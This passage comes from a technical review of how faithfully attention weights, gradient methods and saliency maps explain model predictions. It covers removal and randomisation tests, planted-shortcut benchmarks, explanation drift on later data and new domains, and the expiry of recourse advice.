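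The bigger problem is that a text or image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. The simple classifier above can score any fragment, but a neural network that has seen only whole reviews may respond unpredictably to "cast and moving script". Bastings and Filippova describe this as a known problem both for maps made by deleting words and for tests that delete words, and credit the point to a 2019 paper by Hooker and colleagues. If the probability drops, it may be because an important word is missing or because the input is strange. This can also favour one method over another. Deleting words scattered over a sentence breaks the grammar more than deleting a single phrase, so a map with scattered high scores may get a higher comprehensiveness for that reason alone.

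### A removal check on legal predictions

Researchers have applied these measures to a recent system for lawyers. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which laws are relevant to a court case. For each law, three attention heads assign weights to the sentences of the case description, and the system shows the top sentence from each head as the explanation. In one human rights case, the sentence it showed for the article on discrimination was about officers who kept referring to the applicant's Roma origin.

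In the dispute over attention, Pawar and colleagues side with Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention can be one explanation among several. They checked whether the model still predicted the law when they removed the explanation sentences, and when they kept only those sentences. They ran both checks on a collection of Indian criminal cases with 100 possible laws and a collection of European human rights cases with ten.

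| Cases | Predictions | Law dropped after removal | Law kept with only the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

Pawar and colleagues conclude that the explanations are of good quality. They suggest that the European figure is only 12.2 percent because those case descriptions are longer and repetitive. That is plausible, and it is the same effect as with "superb" and "moving". Still, in almost nine out of ten European predictions, removing the sentences presented as the reason does not change the answer.

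Neither column includes a comparison with randomly chosen sentences, so the numbers are hard to interpret. The 90.2 percent for the European cases would be a weak result if three random sentences preserved the prediction 85 percent of the time, but a strong one if they did so only 20 percent of the time. The training also gave three times as much weight to cases where a law applies as to cases where it doesn't, which may make the model quick to predict a law from very little text. The average test case has 57 sentences in the Indian collection and 72 in the European one, so an input of one to three sentences is much shorter than the model's usual input.

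This design suits attention better than most in one respect, because the model encodes each sentence separately before the attention step. A weight on a sentence therefore refers to that sentence, not to a blend with its neighbours. Jain and Wallace's simpler encoder had the same property, and its attention agreed best with other measures of importance.

### Attempts to repair the removal test

One precaution is to remove inputs in several ways and average the results. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed words by deleting them and closing the gap, by setting their attention weights to zero, and by replacing them with a mask token, a placeholder that marks a missing word. For image regions, the placeholder was a vector of zeros. A result that holds on average is less likely to depend on one removal method,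 though all three methods still give the model unusual inputs.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a more thorough remedy. The researcher removes the highest-scored parts of each input from both the training and test data, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on inputs with holes, a loss of accuracy can't be due to the holes being unfamiliar.

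But the retrained network is not the one that the map describes. Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse classifier, for example, relied partly on a source tag in the corner of the photographs, so a faithful map highlights the tag. If a researcher erases all the tags and retrains, the new network can learn to recognise the horses themselves. Its accuracy may hardly fall, and the test would then count against a correct map. Retraining measures how much information about the label was only in the removed parts, which depends more on the data than on the original model. The holes can also reveal the label. If the map leads the researcher to erase the lower left corner only in horse photographs, the new network can identify horses by the hole alone.

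Retraining is also impractical for large language models. The alternative that Huang and Chan refined in 2026 removes words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. In the original version of this soft test, a word with a score of 0.9 stays in the input with a probability of 90 percent, and a word that drops out has its vector set to zero. Let D be the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after this change, and D₀ the distance when all the words are zeroed. Then

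soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft comprehensiveness tends to drop the high-scored words and is calculated as D / D₀. Higher values are better for both measures.

Huang and Chan noticed that the size of the scores determines how much text is left. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from 2024, random scores kept an expected 80 words, three gradient-based methods about 20, and raw attention 17. Because keeping more text brings the output closer to the original, random scores came second out of eight methods on soft sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.052 for raw attention.

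Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where *m* is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 have an average of 0.29. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with an average of 0.45, so the test keeps an expected 1.8 of the four words. Any other map gets its own α and keeps 1.8 words too. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeated this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and used the area under the resulting curve.

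### How the methods rank on language models

Huang and Chan ran the corrected test on three classification tasks and two writing tasks. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model they tested. Value Zeroing measures what happens when a word's internal vectors are set to zero, DeepLIFT is a gradient-like method that compares the input with a baseline, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own hybrid.

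| Method | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Raw attention ranks first on sufficiency and second on comprehensiveness, which is surprising given the results on small classifiers. Huang and Chan emphasise that Grad-ELLM ranks first on comprehensiveness, but its lead is only 0.004. In their main experiments, they also used the same test to choose, for each dataset and model, how many layers Grad-ELLM combines, while most other methods ran with default settings.

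The comparison with random scores is more informative. Every method clearly beat them on sufficiency, but integrated gradients, input-times-gradient and DeepLIFT did slightly worse than random on comprehensiveness. The results for two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were similar. Every method beat random scores on average sufficiency, but none was best overall, and only input-times-gradient was among the top three for both models. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both, but some established methods fell below random in each model.

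Even where a method beat random, it did so only when π was above about 0.5. Most people look at the five or ten darkest words of a map, and this test provides little evidence that those words matter more than others. Huang and Chan leave open whether the maps rank the top words wrongly or the models need more context to do the task. The inputs are also still unnatural, since real text has no zero vectors.

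Huang and Chan also ran an older kind of test, deleting words outright in steps of 5 percent and recording how often the predicted class changed. Attention ranked first on Mistral-7B and third on Llama-3.1-8B, and nearly all methods beat random order. The ranking changed again when they kept the attention weights from the original run fixed, with several gradient methods doing consistently better than raw attention. So attention does comparatively well when the model can redistribute its attention after a removal, but less well at showing how much each word's content contributed in the original run.

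### High scores on words that lower the prediction

A word can strongly affect a prediction by counting against it, but someone who sees the word highlighted will usually take it as a reason for the output. To find out how often highlighted parts count against the prediction, Liu and colleagues removed the part of the input with the largest absolute score and checked whether the probability of the predicted class rose or fell. They counted a violation if the score was positive and the probability rose. They tested nine explanation methods on six tasks, including questions about photographs, where the parts are image regions.

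Raw attention and norm-weighted attention did worst. Scaled attention usually did best, and for transformers the 2021 rule of Chefer and colleagues was best. Liu and colleagues also tried versions of scaled attention that use only the gradient's size or only its sign. The table shows the percentage of violations for restaurant and business reviews, news topics, and questions about images.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
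|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of raw attention mainly to its lack of a sign. The table only partly supports this, because on all three datasets, using the gradient's size without its sign cut violations at least as much as using its sign without its size. Raw attention also often picks the wrong word.

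Their test also detected errors that the usual measures miss. In two of the image models, raw attention had a violation rate of about 40 percent, yet it scored at least as well as scaled attention on sufficiency. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness add or remove many parts of the input together, so one badly wrong part at the top hardly changes the score. That error matters much more to a reader who looks only at the darkest region.

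No method passed in every case; integrated gradients, for example, had 4 percent violations on one model and 23 percent on another. In the text classifiers, adding layers increased violations for almost every method, and scaled attention did worse on transformers than on simpler networks. These models date from before 2022 and are far smaller than current ones, so the percentages are only of historical interest. Because violations tended to rise with depth, scaled attention's error rate in a model with 80 layers could be higher than the 2 to 6 percent measured here.

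### Scrambling the network

Randomisation tests keep the input intact and change the network instead. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, Guided Backpropagation still produced the outline of a bird after random values had replaced every learned weight, so the outline could not show what the network had learned.

Raw attention would fail the first step of this test simply because of the order of computation. Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the layer nearest the output first, and a network computes its attention weights before it reaches that layer. Scrambling it can therefore change every prediction without changing the attention map. Scaled attention would change, because the gradient passes through the last layer.

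The scrambling test can rule out a method, but passing it doesn't show that the method is faithful. A program that assigned scores at random, using the network's weights as its seed, would pass because it would produce a completely different map for every scrambled network.

A method might fail this test even if its maps are faithful. A convolutional network with random weights still processes neighbouring pixels together, so its output can depend strongly on edges, and a faithful map of that network might also show an outline of the bird. The result is clearest when the map is practically identical before and after the weights are randomized, as it was for Guided Backpropagation. When the two maps are only similar, the conclusion depends on how one measures similarity and on how similar two faithful maps would be.

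Another version scrambles the attention weights themselves. Rizzo, Conati and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Saliency-based Explanations for Deep Learning Models*, applied it to colour correction in video. They built nine networks to estimate the colour of the light in a video's last frame. Some weighted image regions or frames by attention, which a separate module computes. Others used "confidence", an extra output of the image layers that indicates how far to rely on each region's colour estimate. A third group used confidence for regions and attention for frames.

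The first test replaced the learned weights with random ones. Errors rose significantly in all nine networks, so all nine passed. The second test, adapted from Wiegreffe and Pinter, transferred the learned weights to a simpler network that could not combine information across regions or frames. To pass, the simpler network had to do better with the transferred weights than with its own, and better than the full network with random weights. Only three configurations passed, all of which used confidence to weight image regions, and every network that used attention alone failed.

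Rizzo and colleagues conclude that attention is not faithful in this task and that confidence is, but their tests do not establish either claim. The first test showed that the networks' accuracy depended on their attention weights. The second, like Wiegreffe and Pinter's original, measures only whether the weights are useful to a different network, so its result does not settle whether they are faithful. The study also used only 600 videos from a single dataset.

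### Attention or saliency methods

In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova questioned the purpose of this comparison, pointing out that papers on attention as explanation often leave the goal and the user unstated. Usually the goal is to find the input words that mattered most for a prediction, and the user is a developer who wants to debug the model. Saliency methods, by which they mean methods based on gradients, relevance propagation or deletion, were designed for this goal. Attention was designed to improve translation and just happens to provide one number per word.

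They found it ironic that researchers judged attention by how well it agrees with gradients, because if gradients are the standard, a developer can use them directly. They also cited a 2019 study in which saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention did, even in translation, where attention maps had looked best.

Bastings and Filippova limit their claim. They accept that studying what attention heads do is a legitimate goal of its own, and that attention may be useful for other people and purposes. In one study they cite, people finished a task faster with highlights from attention trained on human annotations.

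A developer advised to use saliency methods still has to choose one. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) compared two attention-based methods with five newer attribution methods on five datasets, using a recurrent network and a transformer. Attention did not correlate strongly with any of the five, but on the transformer, no two methods correlated strongly. Low agreement with gradients or LIME is therefore not evidence against attention in particular, and the paper recommends that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, as the three-word review showed.

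The paper instead suggests that people check whether an explanation matches human intuition for the task. This would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Later results also make the choice between attention and saliency less clear. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the product of attention and gradient outperformed input-times-gradient and integrated gradients, which Bastings and Filippova would have recommended. On Llama-3.1-70B, raw attention did at least as well as the gradient methods on both soft removal measures. Raw attention is still not a safe choice for debugging, because a third or more of its top-scored parts may count against the prediction. But Bastings and Filippova's claim that there is no argument at all for attention, given this goal and user, is now too strong.

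### Planting the answer

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), which Filippova also co-wrote, presents a way to choose between saliency methods. It starts with an example sentence in which four common methods disagree about the word "eastwood". One ranks it highest, two rank it lowest and one puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to rely on actors' names can't tell from these rankings whether the suspicion is right.

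They solve this by training a model to use a known shortcut. They invented special tokens absent from the original data, inserted them into copies of real texts, and labeled those copies by the tokens alone. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another "negative". In a harder version, a token determines the label only if a second token is also present. In the hardest, both tokens are present and their order determines the label. The harder versions imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the 3 means nothing by itself. Earlier studies had found that BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains such a rating.

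The planted texts made each dataset 20 percent larger. To confirm that the models used the tokens, Bastings and colleagues tested them on new texts in which only the tokens determined the label. Accuracy was at least 99.7 percent. Models trained on the original data had chance accuracy of 50 percent on the same texts, so the other words did not reveal the label. On ordinary texts, accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the models could still do the original task.

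A good map should then rank the planted tokens at the top. Precision is the share of the top *k* tokens that were planted, where *k* is the number planted. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to go to find all of them. If a map ranks one of two planted tokens first and the other fifth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 5.

Bastings and colleagues tested plain gradients, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and LIME on BERT and a recurrent network, using three datasets and many settings for each method. Some of the most popular settings did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Details such as the baseline for integrated gradients, or whether the gradient was computed from the probability or from the score before it, could make a large difference. A claim that integrated gradients is faithful should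 therefore specify the settings and the model.

Planting a known answer is the cleanest of these test designs because nobody has to damage the input or guess what the model uses. Its weakness is that the planted clue is unusually simple. One or two strange tokens fully determine the label, while an ordinary prediction may depend a little on each of thirty words. A method that finds the planted tokens may still misjudge how much each of those words contributes. Developers can partly address this by planting the kind of shortcut they suspect their own model uses, then choosing the method that finds it.

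Attention was not among the methods tested. The closest equivalent is Pruthi and colleagues' pronoun task, where the correct explanation was also known and a network could be trained so that its attention map did not show it.

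## Tests on later data, other domains and replaced models

Most tests of faithfulness use inputs from the same source and period as the model's training data. Once in use, a model soon receives different inputs, and a method that identified the words the model relied on in last year's texts may miss them in this year's. Zhao and colleagues tested eight attribution methods for this problem, including a hybrid method called scaled attention.

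### Fresh maps on later texts

They trained BERT classifiers on six collections of English text: news articles, two sets of fact-checked claims, and reviews of digital music, pantry goods and local businesses. Each classifier was tested on one set of texts from the training period and two from later. In FactCheck, a collection of true and false stories, the training texts end in May 2019. The first of the later test sets runs from then until May 2020, and the second until July 2021. The longest gap between training and testing was about three years, in the Yelp business reviews. The classifiers stayed fixed, so any change in the scores came from the new texts.

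Zhao and colleagues used versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in which a higher score is better for both. They masked the top 2, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words, or kept only those words, and averaged the results. They then divided each method's score by the score of a random ranking. If masking a method's top words lowers the probability by 0.30 and masking random words lowers it by 0.10, the result is 3. A result of 1 means the method is no better than chance.

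The table shows the results for scaled attention and the F1 score of each classifier. Each cell gives the value for the training period, then the values for the two later periods.

| Collection | Classifier's F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.1, 87.5, 85.5 | 2.95, 2.96, 3.08 | 1.51, 1.48, 1.49 |
| X-FACT | 38.2, 37.4, 38.2 | 1.64, 1.74, 1.58 | 1.16, 1.15, 1.14 |
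| FactCheck | 71.1, 70.6, 73.5 | 2.85, 0.99, 1.06 | 2.80, 1.15, 1.26 |
| Amazon digital music | 69.3, 63.7, 58.2 | 2.71, 2.63, 2.52 | 1.31, 1.19, 1.16 |
| Amazon pantry | 69.6, 68.2, 68.1 | 2.14, 2.13, 2.12 | 2.18, 2.14, 2.06 |
| Yelp | 60.3, 59.2, 61.0 | 2.52, 2.30, 2.27 | 2.16, 2.39, 2.39 |

Zhao and colleagues found that faithfulness did not consistently fall along with accuracy. They had expected it to, because a less accurate model should also be less confident, and both measures of faithfulness depend on the model's confidence. On AG News, F1 fell by 3.6 points between the training period and the latest texts, while comprehensiveness rose for seven of the eight methods. On digital music, F1 fell by 11.1 points, but the comprehensiveness of scaled attention fell by only 7 percent. On Yelp, the two measures of faithfulness moved in opposite directions.

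The paper concludes that whether faithfulness rises or falls depends on the method, but its comprehensiveness scores fell between the training period and the latest texts in 35 of the 48 combinations of method and collection. This is weak evidence of a general decline, because many of the falls are tiny and some are for methods that were no better than chance to begin with.

Scaled attention was the most robust method in the sense that it had the highest comprehensiveness in 16 of the 18 tests. Its scores still fell on five of the six collections, by 1 to 10 percent on four of them.

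The fifth was FactCheck, where the comprehensiveness of scaled attention fell from 2.85 to about 1. Zhao and colleagues write that the method beat random by a large margin in all settings, but their table contradicts this. All eight methods, not only the hybrids, scored between 0.83 and 1.18 on the later FactCheck texts. The classifier's F1 stayed about the same, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the drop.

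FactCheck is therefore the best evidence for version (a) of the decay claim, that fresh maps become less faithful on changed data. But it is only one of six collections, and its scores don't show why the ratio to random fell. The ratio can fall because the method picks worse words or because masking random words does more damage than before. In the example above, if masking random words lowered the probability by 0.20, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5 even if masking the method's words had the same effect as before.

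### Doubts about sufficiency

Zhao and colleagues also used the maps to train new classifiers. In this design, called FRESH, a method selects the top 20 percent of words in each text, and a second BERT model is trained on those words alone. If they are sufficient for the prediction, the second model should do almost as well as one trained on the full text.

The second model's results did not match the sufficiency scores. On AG News, the words chosen by DeepLIFT scored below random on sufficiency in every period, while those chosen by input-times-gradient scored above it. Yet on the latest texts, the second model reached an F1 of 81.6 with DeepLIFT's words and 73.7 with input-times-gradient's.

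Zhao and colleagues then trained the second model to copy the first model's predictions instead of the correct labels. On the later Yelp reviews, it reproduced about 80 percent of those predictions from the words DeepLIFT selected and 55 percent from the words input-times-gradient selected. They conclude that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure of faithfulness on later data, and they doubt it for the training period as well.

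The experiment doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Sufficiency measures what the original model does with a fragment. The second model was trained on fragments, so it can use information in them that the original didn't use. Tests that retrain a network on damaged images have the same problem.

The choice of words can also reveal the prediction. Scaled attention uses the gradient for the predicted class, so the words it picks depend partly on the prediction. If a method tended to pick verbs when the model predicted "false" and nouns when it predicted "true", a second model could recover the prediction from the part of speech alone, even if those words had not influenced the first model.

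The measures gave very different results on FactCheck. The second model reproduced almost all of the first model's predictions in all three periods when given the words selected by scaled attention. But in the later periods, masking the top words had no more effect than masking random ones. Both results could be correct if the stories contain many words that each support the prediction, because the highlighted words would then be sufficient but not necessary. The same pattern would also appear if the choice of words revealed the first model's prediction to the second.

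Scaled attention's lead over other methods holds up fairly well despite these doubts, since it led on comprehensiveness as well as sufficiency. In the FRESH experiment, classifiers trained on the words it selected did better than those trained on input-times-gradient's words on all six collections, and better than those trained on DeepLIFT's words on five. The changes over time are less certain, because comprehensiveness also gives the model texts with words removed, and the removal may affect later texts differently from earlier ones. A change of a few percent between periods is too small to interpret.

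### Higher faithfulness in unfamiliar domains

A change of domain, for example from film reviews to product reviews, is usually more abrupt than a few years of drift. In a 2022 study described by Zhao and colleagues, Chrysostomou and Aletras trained text classifiers on one domain and tested them on another. Unexpectedly, the explanations were more faithful in the new domain than in the training domain.

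One possible reason is that unfamiliar text contains fewer words that the classifier responds to, so each prediction depends on fewer words. For example, the simple classifier that scored "superb cast and moving script" responds only to "superb" and "moving". In the product review "superb kettle with sturdy base", the only word it responds to is "superb", and both maps correctly rank that word first.

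| Review | Probability of "positive" | Without "superb" | Comprehensiveness | Ratio to a random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.222 | 3.1 |
| Kettle | 0.818 | 0.378 | 0.440 | 5 |

Comprehensiveness doubles and the ratio to random also rises, although the classifier is the same and the map is right in both cases. This happens because nothing else in the kettle review keeps the probability high once "superb" is removed. The same effect could explain why comprehensiveness rose on the later AG News articles, where accuracy fell.

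If this is the reason, higher scores in a new domain do not mean the method has become better at finding the important words. Scores can also fall when the method has not become worse, because more redundant clues in later texts lower comprehensiveness for every method, including a perfect one. To separate changes in the method's accuracy from changes in the texts, a researcher could plant a known clue in both old and new texts and check how often each method finds it.

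### Images from other sources and decades

The evidence for images is more limited. In *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025) studied methods that explain a prediction by selecting a small set of image regions. They also built a hybrid method that uses the model's uncertainty to help select the regions. They estimate uncertainty by adding random noise to the network's weights several times and measuring how strongly the output responds to small changes in the network's activity. The method gives priority to regions for which this response looks typical of the training data.

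They measured faithfulness with insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from an empty image, adds regions in the map's order of importance and averages the class probability along the way. A higher average is better, because a good map makes the probability rise early. Deletion removes the regions in the same order, so a lower average is better.

Their main comparison started with CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They then used NABirds, a related bird collection, as well as small pictures of objects that are not animals and CUB photographs with added noise and distortions. The table shows the results for one way of dividing the images into regions. Each cell lists insertion first, then deletion.

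| Images | Existing selection method | Hybrid with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.725, 0.027 | 0.737, 0.027 |
| NABirds | 0.523, 0.017 | 0.556, 0.016 |
| Objects, no animals | 0.311, 0.026 | 0.349, 0.026 |
| Distorted CUB | 0.368, 0.018 | 0.380, 0.017 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the existing methods degrade severely on unfamiliar images. Insertion scores fell, which supports this, but deletion scores also fell, and a lower deletion score is better. Both would fall if the network became less confident. If its probability for every partial image were halved, an insertion score of 0.8 would become 0.4 and a deletion score of 0.04 would become 0.02, even if the map ranked the regions exactly as well as before. The study did not compare the maps with a random ranking, so it does not show how much of the fall in insertion scores is due to worse maps.

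The hybrid scored slightly better than the existing method in nearly every comparison, but its scores fell almost as much. On NABirds, its insertion score fell by 25 percent, compared with 28 percent for the existing method. On the distorted photographs, both methods' scores fell by about half.

In object detection, the hybrid's advantage was less clear. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, it raised the insertion score from 0.351 to 0.373 but worsened the deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.073 to 0.126. The pattern was similar on most of the unfamiliar images. Adding uncertainty seems to help somewhat, but it did not prevent the decline. None of the methods in the study used attention weights.

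In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) covered a much longer period. They used about 38,000 American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013 to train and test networks that classify a person's sex. Two of their convolutional networks lost almost 14 percentage points of accuracy on average when tested on years after their training data. A small network without built-in assumptions about images lost only 7 points, though it started from a much lower accuracy.

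Holzinger and Colletti used gradient saliency maps to look for the cause. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the map of a convolutional network shrank from scattered points on the cheeks and mouth to two bright spots at the eyes. They argue that the network had learned precise details specific to the training period, which made it vulnerable to changes in style.

This may be right, but the study compared the maps only by visual inspection and did not cover the eyes in the portraits to check whether the prediction depended on them. The two maps also describe different networks, so some difference is expected. The study is good evidence that accuracy decays over decades, but it does not test whether the maps also decay.

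### A fraud detector over four periods

Ozechi applied a fixed model to four consecutive periods of payment data and measured how faithful its explanations were in each. The model was an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees used to detect unusual transactions. Each tree repeatedly splits the transactions at random values of random features. An unusual transaction is separated from the rest after only a few splits, so the forest gives it a high score.

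A method called ExIFFI explains the score by crediting the features used in the splits. The credit for each split is the number of training transactions in the group before the split, divided by the number that remain with the transaction being explained afterwards. If a split on the amount moves a transaction from a group of 1,000 into a group of 10, the amount receives a credit of 100. If the new group had 500 transactions, the credit would be 2. ExIFFI adds up each feature's credits over all trees and scales the totals to sum to one.

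To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked features with their median values from the training period and measured the relative change in the forest's score. The average change was 3.49, 3.37, 3.27 and 3.17 percent over the four periods. The paper's central finding is this decline, which it reports as a 9.1 percent fall in fidelity. Replacing the features ExIFFI ranked highest always changed the score much more than replacing random ones, and about 24 times as much when only one feature was replaced.

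Fidelity falls steadily, but the model's age may not be the cause. Ozechi also trained a separate forest on each of the four periods and tested all of them on every period. All five forests had their highest fidelity on the first period. The forest trained on the fourth period had its lowest fidelity on that same period, where it should have done best if explanations became less faithful as a model aged. The later transactions may be harder to explain with five features.

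The top five features also held only 17 to 18 percent of the forest's total importance, and the rest was spread over about 200 features. A bank that shows a customer only the top five leaves out most of the explanation, even in the first period.

Ozechi sensibly recommends monitoring explanations separately, because accuracy can stay high while explanations get worse. That did not happen in this experiment, so FactCheck is a better example. Here, the forest's ability to detect fraud fell much more than the fidelity of its explanations. F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between missed fraud and false alarms, fell by 46 percent, so anyone monitoring the detector would have seen a problem.

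### Explanations kept after the model is replaced

Version (c) of the decay claim concerns explanations saved before a change. Ozechi tested this by applying the original forest's explanations to updated forests. In the second period, replacing the old explanation's top five features changed an updated forest's score by 2.9 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the updated forest's own top five and 0.2 percent for five random features. The old explanation therefore kept 72 percent of the new one's fidelity. In the other periods, it kept 75, 77 and 72 percent.

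Whether this steady gap is a result about drift depends on how Ozechi trained the updated forests, which the paper describes in two ways. The methods section says each forest learned from a single period, but the results section says each learned from all the data up to that period.

The difference matters because, under the second description, the old and new forests share much of their training data. The original forest was trained on about 354,000 transactions, and each period adds 59,000, so the original transactions would make up 86 percent of the training data for the first update and 60 percent for the fourth. Under the first description, the forests would share no training data.

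Ozechi's experiment also lacks a control that compares two isolation forests trained on the same transactions. Isolation forests are random, so the two would have different trees and somewhat different explanations. If an explanation from one kept only 75 percent of its fidelity on the other, the whole loss would come from replacing the model, not from drift. In that case, one would expect the gap to stay the same from period to period.

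Whether replacing the model causes the loss would matter to a bank deciding which saved explanations to keep. If it does, a bank that keeps the same model for years has no reason to discard them, but a bank that retrains every week does, even if the data is nearly identical.

The result comes from a single-author preprint that used one fraud dataset and reported no error margins. An isolation forest also has no attention weights or gradients, and Zhao and colleagues tested scaled attention only on fixed models. A direct test would save scaled attention maps from one classifier, replace it with a newer one, and mask the words the saved maps ranked highest in the same texts. Repeating the test with a third classifier, trained on the old data with another random seed, would show how much of any loss in faithfulness came from replacement alone.

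A developer can also compare the attributions of two model versions before deciding whether to keep old explanations. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract one from the other:

Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

Here φ_A(x) and φ_B(x) are the attributions for the same input x under the old and new models. If income's score is 0.5 under the old model and 0.1 under the new one, the difference is −0.4, so any saved explanation that names income needs rechecking.

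Hemmat and Fatemi compared feature importance before and after a model update in 45 pairs of small models, such as random forests and support vector machines. The ten most important features were identical in five pairs, where the update had barely altered the model. One of these pairs, for example, differed only in how the software searched for similar cases. Changes to a model's structure produced larger differences.

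They also report correlations of up to 0.998 between the size of the attribution change and the change in the model's output. Their method accounts for some of this, because it computes a feature's attribution as the model's output minus its output without that feature, so the change in output is part of every attribution change. The paper also contains stray citation markers of the kind chatbots leave in text, which suggests that nobody checked it carefully. Subtracting the old attributions from the new ones still takes little computation and helps find explanations that an update has made obsolete.

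### Advice that expires

Researchers have studied expiry most directly for algorithmic recourse. In the experiment by Kostrzewa and colleagues, recourse advice expired because the classifier kept changing, but such advice can also expire when the model stays the same.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of Alice, who is refused a loan and told to get a degree. By the time she finishes it, her finances and the economy have changed. Recomputing the advice then doesn't solve the problem, because the new advice might be to raise her income by 10 percent, and her circumstances could change again before she does.

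They analyse a simple case in which a fixed model approves applicants whose financial position X is at least zero. Apart from random noise, the position at time *t* follows

Xₜ = α Xₜ₋₁ − c *t*

where α is the share of the previous position that carries over and *c* sets the strength of a downward trend, such as a worsening economy. Take α = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and a starting position of −0.2. The bank tells the applicant to improve her position by 0.2, which would be enough today.

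| Time | Position without action | Improvement needed | Position after following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.25 |

If she needs three periods to make the improvement the bank recommended, she is still refused, even though the model never changed and the advice was correct when the bank gave it.

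A bank could add a safety margin and recommend an improvement of 0.5. De Toni and colleagues prove that any fixed margin will eventually be too small under some trend. This is a worst-case result, and a generous margin may be enough if the trend is weak or the applicant acts quickly. But a large margin makes the advice harder to follow. De Toni and colleagues propose basing the advice on a forecast of the applicant's future position, so its reliability depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

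They also prove that advice tailored to one person cannot in general be optimal if her future contains any randomness, because the bank would have to know in advance which chance events will affect her. The bank can still give advice that works on average for people like her.

Competition is another reason advice can fail. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated applicants competing for ten loans in each round. The simulation starts with 100 applicants, and eight to twelve more join each round. The ten with the highest scores get a loan and leave. The others learn what score would have been enough, and some improve their features to reach it before applying again.

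Fonseca and colleagues consider people who were refused a loan and then reached the previous round's threshold, and measure reliability as the share of them who received a loan. If 40 people follow the advice and reach the threshold but only ten loans are available, reliability cannot be higher than 25 percent. If newcomers with better scores take eight of those loans, leaving two, reliability falls to 5 percent.

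In the simulations where people followed the advice exactly, reliability was close to zero once applicants had at least about a 50 percent chance of acting on it and at least nine new people arrived per round. The threshold hardly moved, and the advice failed because too many people reached the same score at once. Reliability varied more when people could overshoot or undershoot the recommended change. The applicants were artificial and had two random features, so the percentages do not transfer to any real bank. The problem of limited loans does apply wherever more applicants follow the advice than there are places.

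Neither mechanism carries over directly to saliency maps. Advice predicts what will happen after someone acts, but a map describes a decision the model has already made. If a map faithfully shows that Alice's income lowered her score in March, it still correctly describes that decision after the economy changes or other people apply. A new map can also be computed in seconds, whereas following advice to get a degree takes years. The simulation by Fonseca and colleagues is an especially poor analogy, because advice failed there even though the model's scoring didn't change.

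The recourse results apply when someone turns a map into advice. Suppose a lender sees that income had the largest negative score and tells Alice to earn more. Like any other recourse recommendation, this advice can later become invalid. It may also have been wrong from the start, given the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods such as SHAP. Even if the lender checks the advice by rerunning the model with a higher income, it still has to estimate whether the result will hold when Alice applies again.

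## Tests of saliency maps at new hospitals

A radiologist who dismisses a model's finding because the heat map highlights the shoulder is applying the rule that a map highlighting the wrong area indicates an error. Version (b) of the decay claim is that such rules, learned in one place, fail in another. Chest X-rays are well suited to testing this because hospitals in several countries have released large labelled collections, and radiologists have marked the locations of findings on some of the images.

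### Where the maps point

The first studies tested only whether saliency maps point to the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others independently marked the same findings as a human benchmark. A map scored a hit if its highest-valued pixel fell inside the outline drawn by the first two radiologists.

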